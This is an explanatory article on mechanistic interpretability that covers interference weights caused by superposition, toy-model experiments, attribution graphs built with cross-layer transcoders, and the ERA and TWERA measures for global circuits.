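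The experiment shows that superposition can produce the pattern in the language model's plots. The researchers know the toy model's features without having to learn a dictionary, and every unwanted weight comes from representing 100 features in 20 dimensions. The experiment doesn't rule out other causes of the language model's central hump.

The copying task is also unusually easy to analyse. All the needed weights have the same ideal value, 1, while the minimum root-mean-square size of the interference weights is about 0.20 for directions of length 1. A suitable size cutoff would separate most of the needed weights from most of the interference weights. The base64 histogram suggests that a cutoff would work less well in language models.

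### When real and accidental weights have the same size

Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder circuit, in which each output depends on several possible inputs with different strengths:

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

The matrix *A* holds the ideal weights from 128 input features to 128 output features. It consists of eight blocks along the diagonal, each joining 16 input features to 16 output features. Within a block, each weight has a 10% chance of being nonzero, and the nonzero weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every entry of *v* is −0.1, which acts as a small threshold. Each input feature is on for 30% of inputs.

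The network has to imitate this circuit through only 16 dimensions:

h = W_down · x, then y′ = ReLU(W_up · h + b)

The toy model needs separate matrices for compressing and expanding because the ideal connection strength from feature *j* to feature *i* may differ from the ideal strength from *i* to *j*. The virtual weights are the 16,384 entries of *U* = W_up · W_down. Only about 205 entries of *A* are nonzero, which is 1.25% of the total, or 1.6 needed weights per output.

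In this network, the sizes of real and interference weights overlapped strongly. An example with round numbers shows what this does to a cutoff. Suppose the 205 real weights keep their ideal values, and the other 16,179 are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. Since no ideal weight is negative, the cutoff can discard all negative weights at once. These are the expected numbers of weights above it:

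| Cutoff | Real weights kept | Interference weights kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 164 | about 2,570 |
| 0.4 | 123 | about 370 |
| 0.6 | 82 | about 22 |
| 0.8 | 41 | about 1 |

A cutoff of 0.4 removes 82 real weights, and three out of four of the weights that survive are interference. Raising the cutoff to 0.8 leaves almost no interference but removes four fifths of the real weights. No cutoff in between gives a list that is both clean and nearly complete, because the unneeded weights outnumber the real ones by almost 80 to one, so even a small fraction of them is a large number. Shrinkage would make this worse by moving real weights further into the range of the unneeded ones.

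A size cutoff may also remove connections that matter. A modest weight from a source that is often active can affect the loss more than a larger weight from a source that is rarely active. Olah and colleagues then tested whether easily computed statistics of this kind could identify real weights better than size does.

### How much depends on the settings

Olah and colleagues compare their note to a few minutes of preliminary results at a lab meeting. Even in toy models, they found it hard to produce the realistic pattern, in which the two kinds of weight overlap in size but a scatter plot of two seeds stays informative. The block structure of *A* helped, but they couldn't find a setup in which the pattern survived training to convergence.

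Their failed attempts also bear on the evidence from 2023. Sometimes two networks settled into the same best arrangement of features, so the scatter plot collapsed and even the interference weights agreed between seeds. In other cases, the weights differed greatly between the two networks, in an all-or-nothing way. A language model's weight can therefore agree between two seeds without being real, or differ without being interference, so comparing seeds isn't a reliable way to tell which weights are which.

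Training to convergence can also change the shape of the histogram. When Olah and colleagues fully trained copying networks with each feature active on a quarter of inputs, the features formed pentagons. Pentagons have only two sizes of unwanted weight, so the histogram showed separate peaks instead of a smooth hump. The toy histogram's resemblance to a language model's therefore depends on when training stops. The toy explanation could still hold for language models, which may never reach such neat arrangements.

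Arora and colleagues tried to reproduce the harder circuit from the published description. After testing many changes to the code and settings, they consistently matched the original pattern by keeping W_down fixed and training only W_up and the bias. The pattern then appeared across different learning rates and initial weight scales.

Fixing W_down makes the replication more stable but also limits what it shows. The network can learn to read the compressed features, but it can't rearrange the input directions to reduce harmful overlaps. The replication is therefore good evidence that interference weights appear when a crowded arrangement is fixed in advance, but weaker evidence that the same pattern would appear if the network learned the arrangement itself.

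The replication also tested removing many weights together. Arora and colleagues trained a method to rank the virtual weights by how much they help, then kept only the highest-ranked ones. At some cutoff, the loss fell below that of the full network. The interference weights in this toy model were therefore harmful as a group, which measuring one weight at a time can't establish.

In both versions of the harder circuit, each of the 128 input features is on 30% of the time, so an unusually large number, about 38, are on at once in a space of 16 dimensions. Features like the one for Arabic script are on far less often, and rare features seldom interfere in practice. A toy model with so many features on at once may therefore exaggerate how often unwanted weights do damage.

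### Correlated features

In the main experiments, features are active together largely by chance. Features of real text are often correlated, and Olah and colleagues showed that correlation changes the distribution of weights in an experiment with two sets of features that never occur together. Correlation can also make overlap useful.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies this case in autoencoders that, like the copying network, use one matrix to compress features and its transpose to restore them. When features are sparse and weakly correlated, other features add noise to each restored value, and a ReLU has to filter it out. But if the features vary together so closely that their values depend on no more independent quantities than the compressed vector has dimensions, the contributions from other features can reinforce the signal.

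The smallest example stores two features, which always have the same value *z*, in a single dimension. If each is stored with strength 0.707 (1/√2), the stored number is about 1.414*z*. Multiplying it by 0.707 gives back *z* for both. All four virtual weights are 0.5, so half of each feature's restored value comes from the other feature.

Removing the weight between these features halves the restored value, so the weight is real under the loss definition. Its status under the ideal-weight definition is unclear. A circuit that copies each feature separately has a weight of 0 here, but a lifted model trained on this data could use 0.5, 0 or any other value, as long as the two weights into each feature add up to 1. The features never vary separately in this data, so the data can't determine which of these tables is ideal.

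Training may favour such sharing. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found it in ReLU autoencoders that had few dimensions or were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Filtering out noise requires a direction of length about 1 for each feature, so the sum of the squared weights grows with the number of features. In the example above, the squared weights for the two features sum to 1, half what two directions of length 1 would need. In these autoencoders, the directions of related words clustered, so large virtual weights between related features may be part of how a network represents them.

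## Why does an attribution graph for one prompt avoid the problem?

An attribution graph includes only features that are active on its prompt, so it excludes most interference weights without anyone having to identify them. Olah and colleagues write that "avoiding interference weights was our primary motivation for studying attribution graphs".

### How to build the graph

Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on one prompt and then build a simplified copy of it for that prompt, which they call the local replacement model. They make three changes:

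1. CLT features replace the neurons of every MLP layer.
2. An error term at each layer and token makes up the difference between the CLT's output and the true MLP output.
3. The attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) stay fixed at their values from the original run. So do the denominators of the normalisation steps, which rescale a vector before a layer reads it.

The error terms make the copy reproduce the original model's activations and logits exactly on this prompt. Because attention and normalisation are fixed, the only remaining nonlinear step is each feature's threshold. A feature outputs zero if its total input is below the threshold, and otherwise outputs that input.

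The nodes of the graph are the active features (each at a particular token), the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. An edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the value

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s → t) is the combined strength of all the linear routes between the two on this prompt. If both features are at the same token, one route runs straight through the residual stream, and its strength is the virtual weight, which is the same on every prompt. The other routes run through attention heads, so their strength depends on where the heads attend. A target's incoming edges add up to its total input.

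Dunefsky and colleagues had already split each connection into an activation that depends on the input and a weight that doesn't. They also traced contributions through attention heads by multiplying the head's attention score by a fixed term, the product of the head's OV matrix and the target's encoder vector. Their algorithm works backwards from a feature of interest, keeping only the largest contributors at each step. Ameisen and colleagues adapted this approach to CLTs, added the error terms, and chose what to keep based on the whole graph rather than step by step.

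One example uses an invented organisation. The prompt contains "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features for outputting that word's first letter in the right position, and then to a feature for outputting "DAG".

### Why most interference drops out

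Suppose a feature for basketball has a threshold of 1.5 and four incoming virtual weights from features at the same token. The weights from "tulip farming" and "capitalised names" are accidents of superposition. On a prompt about Michael Jordan, and leaving attention aside, the edges might be:

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Activation | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulip farming | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
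| Michael Jordan | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Sports | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Capitalised names | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The total input is 2.5, so the basketball feature is active. Tulip farming would come first in a list of its virtual weights and make the feature look very strange. But tulip farming is inactive on this prompt, so it contributes zero and doesn't appear in the graph, and nobody has to work out that its weight was an accident.

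Almost every source is inactive at a given token, like the tulip feature. Of the ten million features in the CLT for the 18-layer model, an average of 88 are active at a token. Eighty-eight features form fewer than 4,000 pairs, while the whole CLT has roughly 47 trillion virtual weights. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active. Connections between tokens add more edges to a graph, but these also need an active source.

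An active source can still have accidental weights to millions of features that stay below their thresholds. The graph leaves out inactive features, so these weights don't appear either.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges left, and Ameisen and colleagues prune them by their influence on the output. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for its target. In the example, the three nonzero edges have shares of 72%, 24% and 4%. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If *A* is the matrix of shares, the influence matrix is

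B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where *I* is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct connections, the second covers paths with two edges, and so on. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For one acronym prompt, 55 nodes survived at the default setting and 236 at a setting of 95%.

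Pruning therefore removes many accidental connections that have an active source but little effect. It also removes weak real connections, because it ranks edges by strength and not by whether they help the model predict.

### Interference between active features

Pruning won't remove an accidental weight whose source feature is strongly active. Suppose the feature for capitalised names has an activation of 10 instead of 1. Its edge is then 1.0, or 29% of the basketball feature's total input of 3.4, and it appears in the graph like any other edge. On a prompt about tulips, even the weight of 1.4 would reappear in the graph.

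Such an edge correctly describes this one prompt, because the capitalised names did help activate the basketball feature. It becomes misleading when someone reads it as a rule that the model learned because it was useful.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a real case in a one-layer transformer, where the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever "IN" is the current token, the source is active and the weight raises the logit of "utions". In the example studied, other paths lower that logit enough that the weight has little effect on the predictions. A graph traced back from the correct next token would also omit this edge, because the edge leads to a different token.

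Small accidental edges can also add up. In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions, a typical accidental weight was about 0.032. If 88 sources are on with activation 1, their accidental contributions to one target typically total about 0.3 (0.032 × √88), positive or negative, which is three times the size of a real edge of 0.1. Pruning could remove most of these edges individually, which would hide their combined effect on the target.

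### What the graph leaves out

An attribution graph avoids interference by describing only one prompt. Even prompts with the same answer can activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

Leaving out inactive features also hides suppression. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things switch off "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features are off, but a standard graph doesn't contain them. The graph excludes a negative weight that keeps a feature off, just as it excludes an accidental weight to a feature that would have been off anyway.

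The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at the features active on at least one prompt in each pair. Someone who already suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph, but otherwise there are tens of millions of candidates.

Error terms leave another gap, because they have no incoming edges and no interpretation. For a prompt whose correct next word is "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens. The rest started at error terms. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace why because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

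Finally, the graph takes the attention patterns as given. In the graph for the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend, which their graph doesn't explain. For some prompts, this makes the graph nearly useless. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but not why the heads attended to that token instead of another.

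### Explaining where heads attend

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. A head's score for a pair of tokens depends on the residual stream at both: the query token, which receives information, and the key token, which supplies it. If SAE features describe the stream at each token, the score is

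score = Σ a(i) · b(j) · Q(i, j), summed over all pairs of features, plus terms for biases and SAE errors

where a(i) is the activation of feature *i* at the query token, b(j) is the activation of feature *j* at the key token, and Q(i, j) is a fixed number that depends on the head's QK matrix and the two feature directions. Q(i, j) is a kind of virtual weight, so it can also contain interference. But a term is zero unless both features are active, so on a single prompt most of this interference drops out too.

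Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carry each edge of the graph. Two transcoder features may be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the number of layers. So they put SAE features at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. This rules out chains of heads within an edge, though several heads can still contribute to it.

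In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that carried "Sally" forward combined two simple searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" feature from the keys of the relevant heads (about 3–10% of all heads), the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead.

In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They expected it to work out the colour of a banana and compare that with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was right for a banana, and others did so when it was wrong. Weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

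The method explains a head's scores, but the head's attention to one token also depends on its scores for all the others, because a softmax function normalizes them together. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for the other tokens but have no automatic way to find which of those tokens are important. Switching to SAEs also means that the MLP part of an edge no longer has a fixed weight, a problem that transcoders had solved.

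### Unfaithful graphs

Interference is a different problem from unfaithfulness. An interference weight is part of the model, whereas an unfaithful graph shows a mechanism that the model doesn't use. Because the graph describes the local replacement model, it could be free of interference and still be wrong about the original model.

The error terms guarantee an exact match on the unchanged prompt, so that match is no evidence of faithfulness. In an informal note, Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many different algorithms produce the same result. He suggests that "Jacobian matching" might help, requiring the replacement to also match how the original's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs.

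Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects at later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, where 0 would be a perfect match. The differences grew from layer to layer. The direction of the effect became less accurate gradually, while its size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. They suspect that the fixed normalisation is partly responsible. They also kept attention patterns fixed in both models, so the test doesn't cover errors from ignoring changes in attention.

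Another test gave a more favourable result. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graph and measured how much the activations of later features in the original model changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72. However, the researchers point out that such experiments almost automatically confirm direct effects when attention is fixed, because the experiment and the graph then use nearly the same linear calculation. The experiments therefore really test only the indirect effects, which pass through other features.

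Some of these indirect effects appeared as predicted. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku calculating 36 + 59 has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the other mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95. Results like this support the broad outline of a graph, but not the exact value of every edge.

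### Do CLTs skip steps?

The way CLTs are trained may cause one kind of unfaithfulness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training can turn a computation with several steps into a set of one-step shortcuts. The argument starts from a hand-built network with two MLP layers that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them.

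A CLT trained on this network reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but its second-layer features were never active. Its first-layer features activated on particular combinations of the four inputs and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph based on this CLT would miss the step from the XORs to the AND. Transcoders that write to only one layer kept both steps.

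The sparsity penalty helps explain the shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty for an active feature depends on the length of its decoder vectors when concatenated into one vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, have a total length of 4. The penalty also passes the length through a tanh function, which flattens at high values and so reduces the penalty on long vectors further. Extending an early feature to more layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features in later layers.

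The evidence from language models fits this argument but doesn't prove it. In a CLT for GPT2-small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. But CLTs are supposed to merge repeated features into one early feature, as with the chain of Copenhagen features, so some shift towards early layers is intended. Nobody knows the true circuits of these models well enough to tell how much of the shift is a mistake.

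One reader suggested testing the toy network more strictly by feeding it values other than true and false and checking whether the CLT still gives the same outputs. Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that a faithful replacement should behave similarly on new data, but argued that this isn't enough, because two models could both multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The reader replied that unfaithfulness matters to him only when it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

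A shortcut that always gives the right answer is harmless by that standard, but it would still mislead a researcher who wants to know whether a model works through intermediate steps or looks up a memorised answer.

A possible remedy is to penalise the decoder vector for each layer separately, so that a feature writing to four layers incurs the same penalty as four features. Another reader had briefly tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3, a family of open models, and saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

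## Why can single-prompt graphs not simply be averaged into a global circuit?

An attribution graph describes a single prompt. Averaging the graphs from many prompts removes most interference weights, because the average leaves out pairs of features that are never active together. But it also erases connections that keep a feature switched off, and it can rank a negligible connection highly because the two features are often active together.

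### One feature's strongest connections

*Circuit Tracing* shows why virtual weights need some kind of filter. It examines a "say a game name" feature, which sits at layer 13 of an 18-layer model and makes the model more likely to name a game. The paper lists the feature's 20 strongest input connections and 20 strongest output connections, ranked by virtual weight. Only two of the 20 output features are also about naming games. The others include features for base64, calendar dates, car design, peptides and oil refinement. The paper labels nine of the 20 input features "unclear", and none of the rest has an obvious link to games.

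To check how often such connections could matter at all, Ameisen and colleagues also sampled 1,000 features, computed all the virtual weights into and out of them, and recorded which pairs were ever active together on about 150 million tokens. In many size ranges among the smallest weights, fewer than 10% of the pairs were ever active together. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant share connected features that were never active together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes this as a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Ameisen and colleagues' appendix draws the conclusion for the 18-layer model.

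Ameisen and colleagues call the result suggestive, not conclusive, because two features that are never active together in a sample may still be active together elsewhere. A rough calculation shows how much a sample of this size can miss. With 88 of ten million features active at a token, an average feature is active about 1,300 times in 150 million tokens. Two unrelated features with this average frequency have only about a 1% chance of ever being active together, so most accidental weights should go unused. But if a real connection matters on one in 1,000 of the source's tokens, the expected number of such tokens in the sample is only 1.3, and there is about a 27% chance of seeing none.

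### Averaging the edges

If two features are at the same token, the part of their edge that runs straight through the residual stream is the source's activation times the virtual weight. The graph contains this edge only if the target is active too. Averaging it over all the tokens in a dataset gives the expected residual attribution (ERA):

ERA(s, t) = E[ 1(a(t) > 0) · a(s) · V(s, t) ] = E[ 1(a(t) > 0) · a(s) ] · V(s, t)

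E is the average over tokens, and 1(a(t) > 0) is 1 where the target is active and 0 elsewhere. The virtual weight is the same on every token, so it can move outside the average. This makes ERA the virtual weight multiplied by a statistic of how the two features behave on the data. Dunefsky and colleagues had already computed this quantity for their transcoders.

ERA treats a barely active target in the same way as a strongly active one. This is a drawback because weak activations are often polysemantic, so a feature for chess might be slightly active on texts that have nothing to do with chess. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also define a target-weighted form, TWERA:

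TWERA(s, t) = ( E[ a(t) · a(s) ] / E[ a(t) ] ) · V(s, t)

The fraction is a weighted average of the source's activation, in which each token counts in proportion to how active the target is. Suppose the virtual weight is 0.5 and the dataset has five tokens:

| Token | Source activation | Target activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Both features are active only on the first two tokens. For ERA, the source's activations on these tokens add up to 3, which gives 3/5 × 0.5 = 0.3. For TWERA, the products of the two activations add up to 9 and the target's activations add up to 8, which gives 9/8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.56. The source's strong activation on the third token adds nothing to either result because the target is inactive there.

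### How the average can mislead

Take a feature for chess with a threshold of 0.5, and suppose for simplicity that every active feature has an activation of 1. Four earlier features have these connections to it:

| Source | Virtual weight | Share of the chess feature's active tokens on which the source is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides | 1.4 | 0.1% | 0.0014 |
| Chess openings | 0.9 | 0.5% | 0.0045 |
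| Capitalised words | 0.01 | 90% | 0.0090 |
| Checkers | −3.0 | 0% | 0 |

The peptide feature's accidental weight is the largest positive one, but TWERA correctly ranks it below the weight from chess openings because peptides and chess rarely occur together.

The feature for capitalised words ranks first despite its tiny weight. When it is active, it supplies only 2% of the input the chess feature needs, so removing the connection would almost never switch the chess feature off. The feature for chess openings can activate the chess feature by itself, but it does so on few tokens, and the average can be the same for a strong effect on a few tokens as for a negligible effect on many. Ameisen and colleagues found this problem in practice, where many extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values. TWERA therefore removes large accidental weights but also changes which of the remaining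 connections look important.

The checkers feature disappears from the list because it keeps the chess feature off in texts about checkers so reliably that the two are never active together. Its TWERA is therefore zero, the same as for an accidental weight that has never had any effect.

The averages also depend on the dataset, an objection that *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) raises against TWERA. If the dataset contained so many chess manuals that the openings feature was active on half of the chess feature's tokens, its TWERA to the chess feature would rise from 0.0045 to 0.45, although the model and the virtual weight of 0.9 would be unchanged. An edge in a global circuit should represent the source feature's effect whenever it is active, and the virtual weight does that for the direct path. TWERA is an average over one dataset, so it is better suited to choosing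 which virtual weights to examine than to replacing them.

### Losing inhibition

Claude 3.5 Haiku's suppressed "can't answer" features, which single-prompt graphs omit, are similar to the checkers example. Ameisen and colleagues warn that global circuits don't solve this problem if researchers use co-occurrence to filter out interference.

A feature in the one-layer transformer of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows how important negative weights can be. The feature is strongly active on newlines inside blocks of code declarations. It receives about as much input through attention on other whitespace tokens, but those tokens also have strong negative direct weights to it. These weights raise the amount of attention input needed to activate the feature, so it is off or only weakly active there. They are among the most helpful weights into the feature, but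 TWERA would give them little credit because it counts each token in proportion to how active the target feature is.

One remedy is to calculate what the feature's activation would have been without the weight. Suppose the chess feature receives 2.0 from its other inputs and −3.0 from checkers, so its total input is −1.0 and it stays off. Without the checkers connection, its activation would be 2.0. This difference measures the effect that the average counts as zero. The study of the one-layer transformer uses a counterfactual variant of its measure for some weights, which helps with inhibition.

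In a large dictionary, this takes a lot of computation because the suppressed feature could be any inactive one. At a typical token of the 18-layer model, the active features form hundreds of millions of pairs with later features that are off, though most of those later features would have been off even without suppression.

### How TWERA changed the game list

When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the connections of the "say a game name" feature by TWERA in *Circuit Tracing*, the list became much easier to read. The top 20 output features all concern games, including Texas Hold'em, billiards, sudoku, blackjack, bingo and ultimate frisbee, and Base64, peptides and oil refinement no longer appear. The raw weights therefore contained a readable circuit, but it was hidden among larger weights that have little to do with games.

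The input side improved less. Twelve of the 20 features concern games or playing, such as "board games", "rules explanations" and the token "play". The other eight, which include the top five, respond to capitalised tokens or to common tokens such as "of", "in" and the comma.

The formula helps explain why the two sides differ. If two features are unrelated, the average of the product of their activations is the product of their averages, and TWERA reduces to

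TWERA(s, t) = E[ a(s) ] · V(s, t)

The target's frequency has cancelled out, but the source's has not, so a very common source has an advantage with every target. If a comma feature is active on 5% of all tokens, always with activation 1, its virtual weight to an unrelated target is multiplied by 0.05. A board-game feature that is active on 5% of the tokens where the target is active, and nowhere else, gets the same factor, although its link to the target is far more specific.

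Some of the common tokens may still be real inputs. Names of games often follow "a game of" or a comma in a list, and a feature that predicts these names could use those cues. TWERA can't reliably distinguish a real cue from a common token with a small accidental weight, because both can have the same value.

Features that often occur together tend to have related meanings, so any ranking that favours co-occurrence will produce lists that look coherent. A list of 20 sensible labels therefore doesn't show that the ranking is useful. Testing whether it picks out real weights requires comparing it with changes in the loss.

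### Testing cheap measures in a toy network

Olah and colleagues made this comparison in a toy network, where the measured effect of each weight on the loss shows which weights are real. They tested four cheap ways to rank the weights:

- the size of the virtual weight
- its expected attribution, as in ERA
- its target-weighted attribution, as in TWERA
- its frequency, meaning how often the connection does anything

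As an ideal baseline, they also ranked the weights by the measured change in loss itself.

They first scored each ranking by precision and recall. Precision is the share of selected weights that are real, and recall is the share of real weights that are selected. But recall counts every real weight equally, even though leaving out some of them is much worse than leaving out others. They therefore replaced recall with "loss gain", the sum of the loss changes measured for the selected weights, and found this comparison "much more promising".

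The two scores can be very different. Suppose a network has 100 real weights. Removing any one of the ten most important raises the loss by 0.01, and removing any one of the others raises it by 0.0002. A selection that contains the ten important weights and two interference weights has a precision of 83% and a recall of only 10%. But it captures about 85% of the total loss increase, summed over the individual removals. That makes it a good selection for someone who wants to know the main mechanisms, even though it omits 90 real weights.

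Loss gain adds up effects measured one weight at a time, so it can undervalue sources that substitute for each other.

The toy test also provides little evidence about the main strength of ERA and TWERA in language models. In the main toy networks, the input features occur together largely by chance, so all pairs have similar co-occurrence statistics, whereas in a language model some pairs are constantly active together and others never are. A toy network with separate topics, like the one with two sets of features that never occur together, would be a closer test. Olah and colleagues don't recommend one of the four measures over the others.

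*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats ERA and TWERA as approximations of a weight's effectiveness, or how much the weight changes the model's output. Both assume that a large effect on a feature also reaches the output. This can fail, for example when a feature receives a strong input but the features it affects receive stronger inputs from elsewhere. The paper's own measure follows the effect to the output distribution, but the paper describes the three measures as quite similar. It still recommends developing ERA and TWERA because the more direct measures don't scale well to the largest models.

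### Why exact tests don't scale

For a dictionary with *n* features, removing each virtual weight in turn takes on the order of *n*² loss measurements. At a million measurements per second, testing the 47 trillion virtual weights of the largest CLT for the 18-layer model would take about a year and a half. Olah and colleagues worry that researchers will eventually need billions of features. A dictionary with one billion would have 100 times as many features as this CLT and 10,000 times as many virtual weights, so testing them at the same speed would take about 15,000 years.

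ERA and TWERA need much less computation because the amount depends mainly on how many features are active at once. One pass over the data is enough to record which features are active together and how strongly. At 88 active features per token, 150 million tokens produce at most about 570 billion records, many of them for the same pairs. Pairs that never appear have a value of zero, so there is no need to store them or compute their virtual weights. Skipping these pairs is also why the measures miss inhibition.

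Exact tests may still be useful for checking the measures that take less compute. Olah and colleagues suggest measuring the true effects of a small number of weights in a large model and comparing the measures' rankings with those effects.

### Obstacles that have nothing to do with interference

Global circuits would be incomplete even with a perfect filter for interference. ERA and TWERA average only the direct part of each edge, so, like the virtual weights, they miss the information that attention heads move between tokens.

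Position has little effect on the newline feature, but the direct part alone would suggest that the feature depends on how far into the text a token is, because its largest positive direct weights come from positions. Attention also carries position information to the feature, with almost exactly the opposite effect. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* plotted one contribution against the other and found a slope of −0.993, with an r² of 0.912, so the two add up to a roughly constant value.

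Ameisen and colleagues consider computing a separate global weight for each attention head. These weights would be fixed, but using them would also require a general account of when each head attends from one token to another. Heads can also work in sequence. If two features are ten layers apart in a model with 16 heads per layer, there are 160 routes between them through a single head and 11,520 through two. Including longer chains and the direct path, there are about two trillion routes in total.

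Newer tools replace attention with interpretable units as well. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, now offers such graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, using OpenMOSS's "complete replacement models", which combine transcoders with sparse attention units. For each attention unit, the site lists the pairs of features that contribute most to where it attends. These graphs help fill the gap for single prompts and could supply better units for a global description, but the units don't by themselves remove interference between features.

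The features may also be too specific. The twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" shared no active feature, so there was no general "say 'during'" feature whose connections one could list. Ameisen and colleagues found that features become less general as the CLT grows. A smaller CLT would have broader features but capture less of the model's computation.

Overly specific features spread one general rule over many edges. If one concept is split into 50 features and the concept it activates is split into another 50, the connection between them becomes up to 2,500 virtual weights. Each weight is active on only a small share of the relevant prompts, so its average may be low even if the rule is important. Specific features can also keep a general feature from applying to every case. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible feature for US cities that excludes New York and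 Los Angeles because more specific features cover those two.

In single-prompt graphs, the researchers deal with this by grouping similar features by hand. For the prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, they grouped three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, because it only mattered that the word begins with D. On a prompt about digital cameras, the differences between the three might matter. So a grouping that works for one prompt can't simply be reused in a global circuit.

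### Where global weights are readable

Global weights have sometimes been informative. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the inputs to features for harmful requests were features for many specific categories of harm. It makes sense for many narrow features to activate a general one. This pattern holds across prompts, whereas a single-prompt graph would show only the kinds of harm relevant to its prompt. But this is one selected example, and it doesn't show how often a feature's global inputs are this easy to interpret.

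The addition circuit is stronger evidence because it covers a whole task. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept every feature active on at least ten of them. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, or about 4.3 million pairs. Most of the connections in the resulting graph made sense without weighting by co-occurrence.

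The model adds two numbers mainly by using three kinds of feature. "Add" features represent a property of one number, such as its ending in 9. Lookup-table features respond to combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. Sum features represent properties of the answer, such as its ending in 5. The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 connects to features for sums ending in 15, 25 and so on, which presumably also depend on the approximate size of the numbers. The "add 9" feature connects to many lookup-table features, including those for 9 + 9 and 0 + 9. A graph for 36 + 59 shows only a small part of the lookup table.

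The intermediate features have a mathematical explanation. If a feature reads the two numbers directly, its input before the threshold is a sum of one term for each number, plus a constant. Write this input as h(a, b). It then follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four terms and the same constants. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left must exceed its threshold. At least one term on the right must then exceed it too, and the feature would be wrongly active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect a general sum in one step. The lookup-table features detect particular combinations first, and the sum features combine their results.

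The same structure appeared in both models, but the 18-layer model had less precise features. It answered 98.6% of the prompts correctly, compared with 100% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Why a narrow domain is easier

Keeping only one task's features removes most opportunities for interference. In the earlier example with random directions in 1,000 dimensions, a feature has nearly 16,000 accidental overlaps above 0.1 among ten million features, but would have only about five among 2,931. Features for numbers probably point in more similar directions than random ones do, so the true figure may be higher, but there are still far fewer accidental connections to sort through.

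This kind of filter also preserves inhibition. Ameisen and colleagues selected each feature separately, based on whether it was active on enough of the prompts, then examined all the weights between the selected features. If one addition feature always keeps another off, both can still be selected, and the negative weight between them remains visible. ERA and TWERA would set that weight to zero. But the filter also keeps accidental weights between addition features.

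Addition also suits virtual weights because most of the computation happens at the "=" token. Attention brings the two numbers there, and many of the later steps connect features at that token through the direct path. The direct path would miss more of the circuit for a task that depends on comparing words in different parts of a text.

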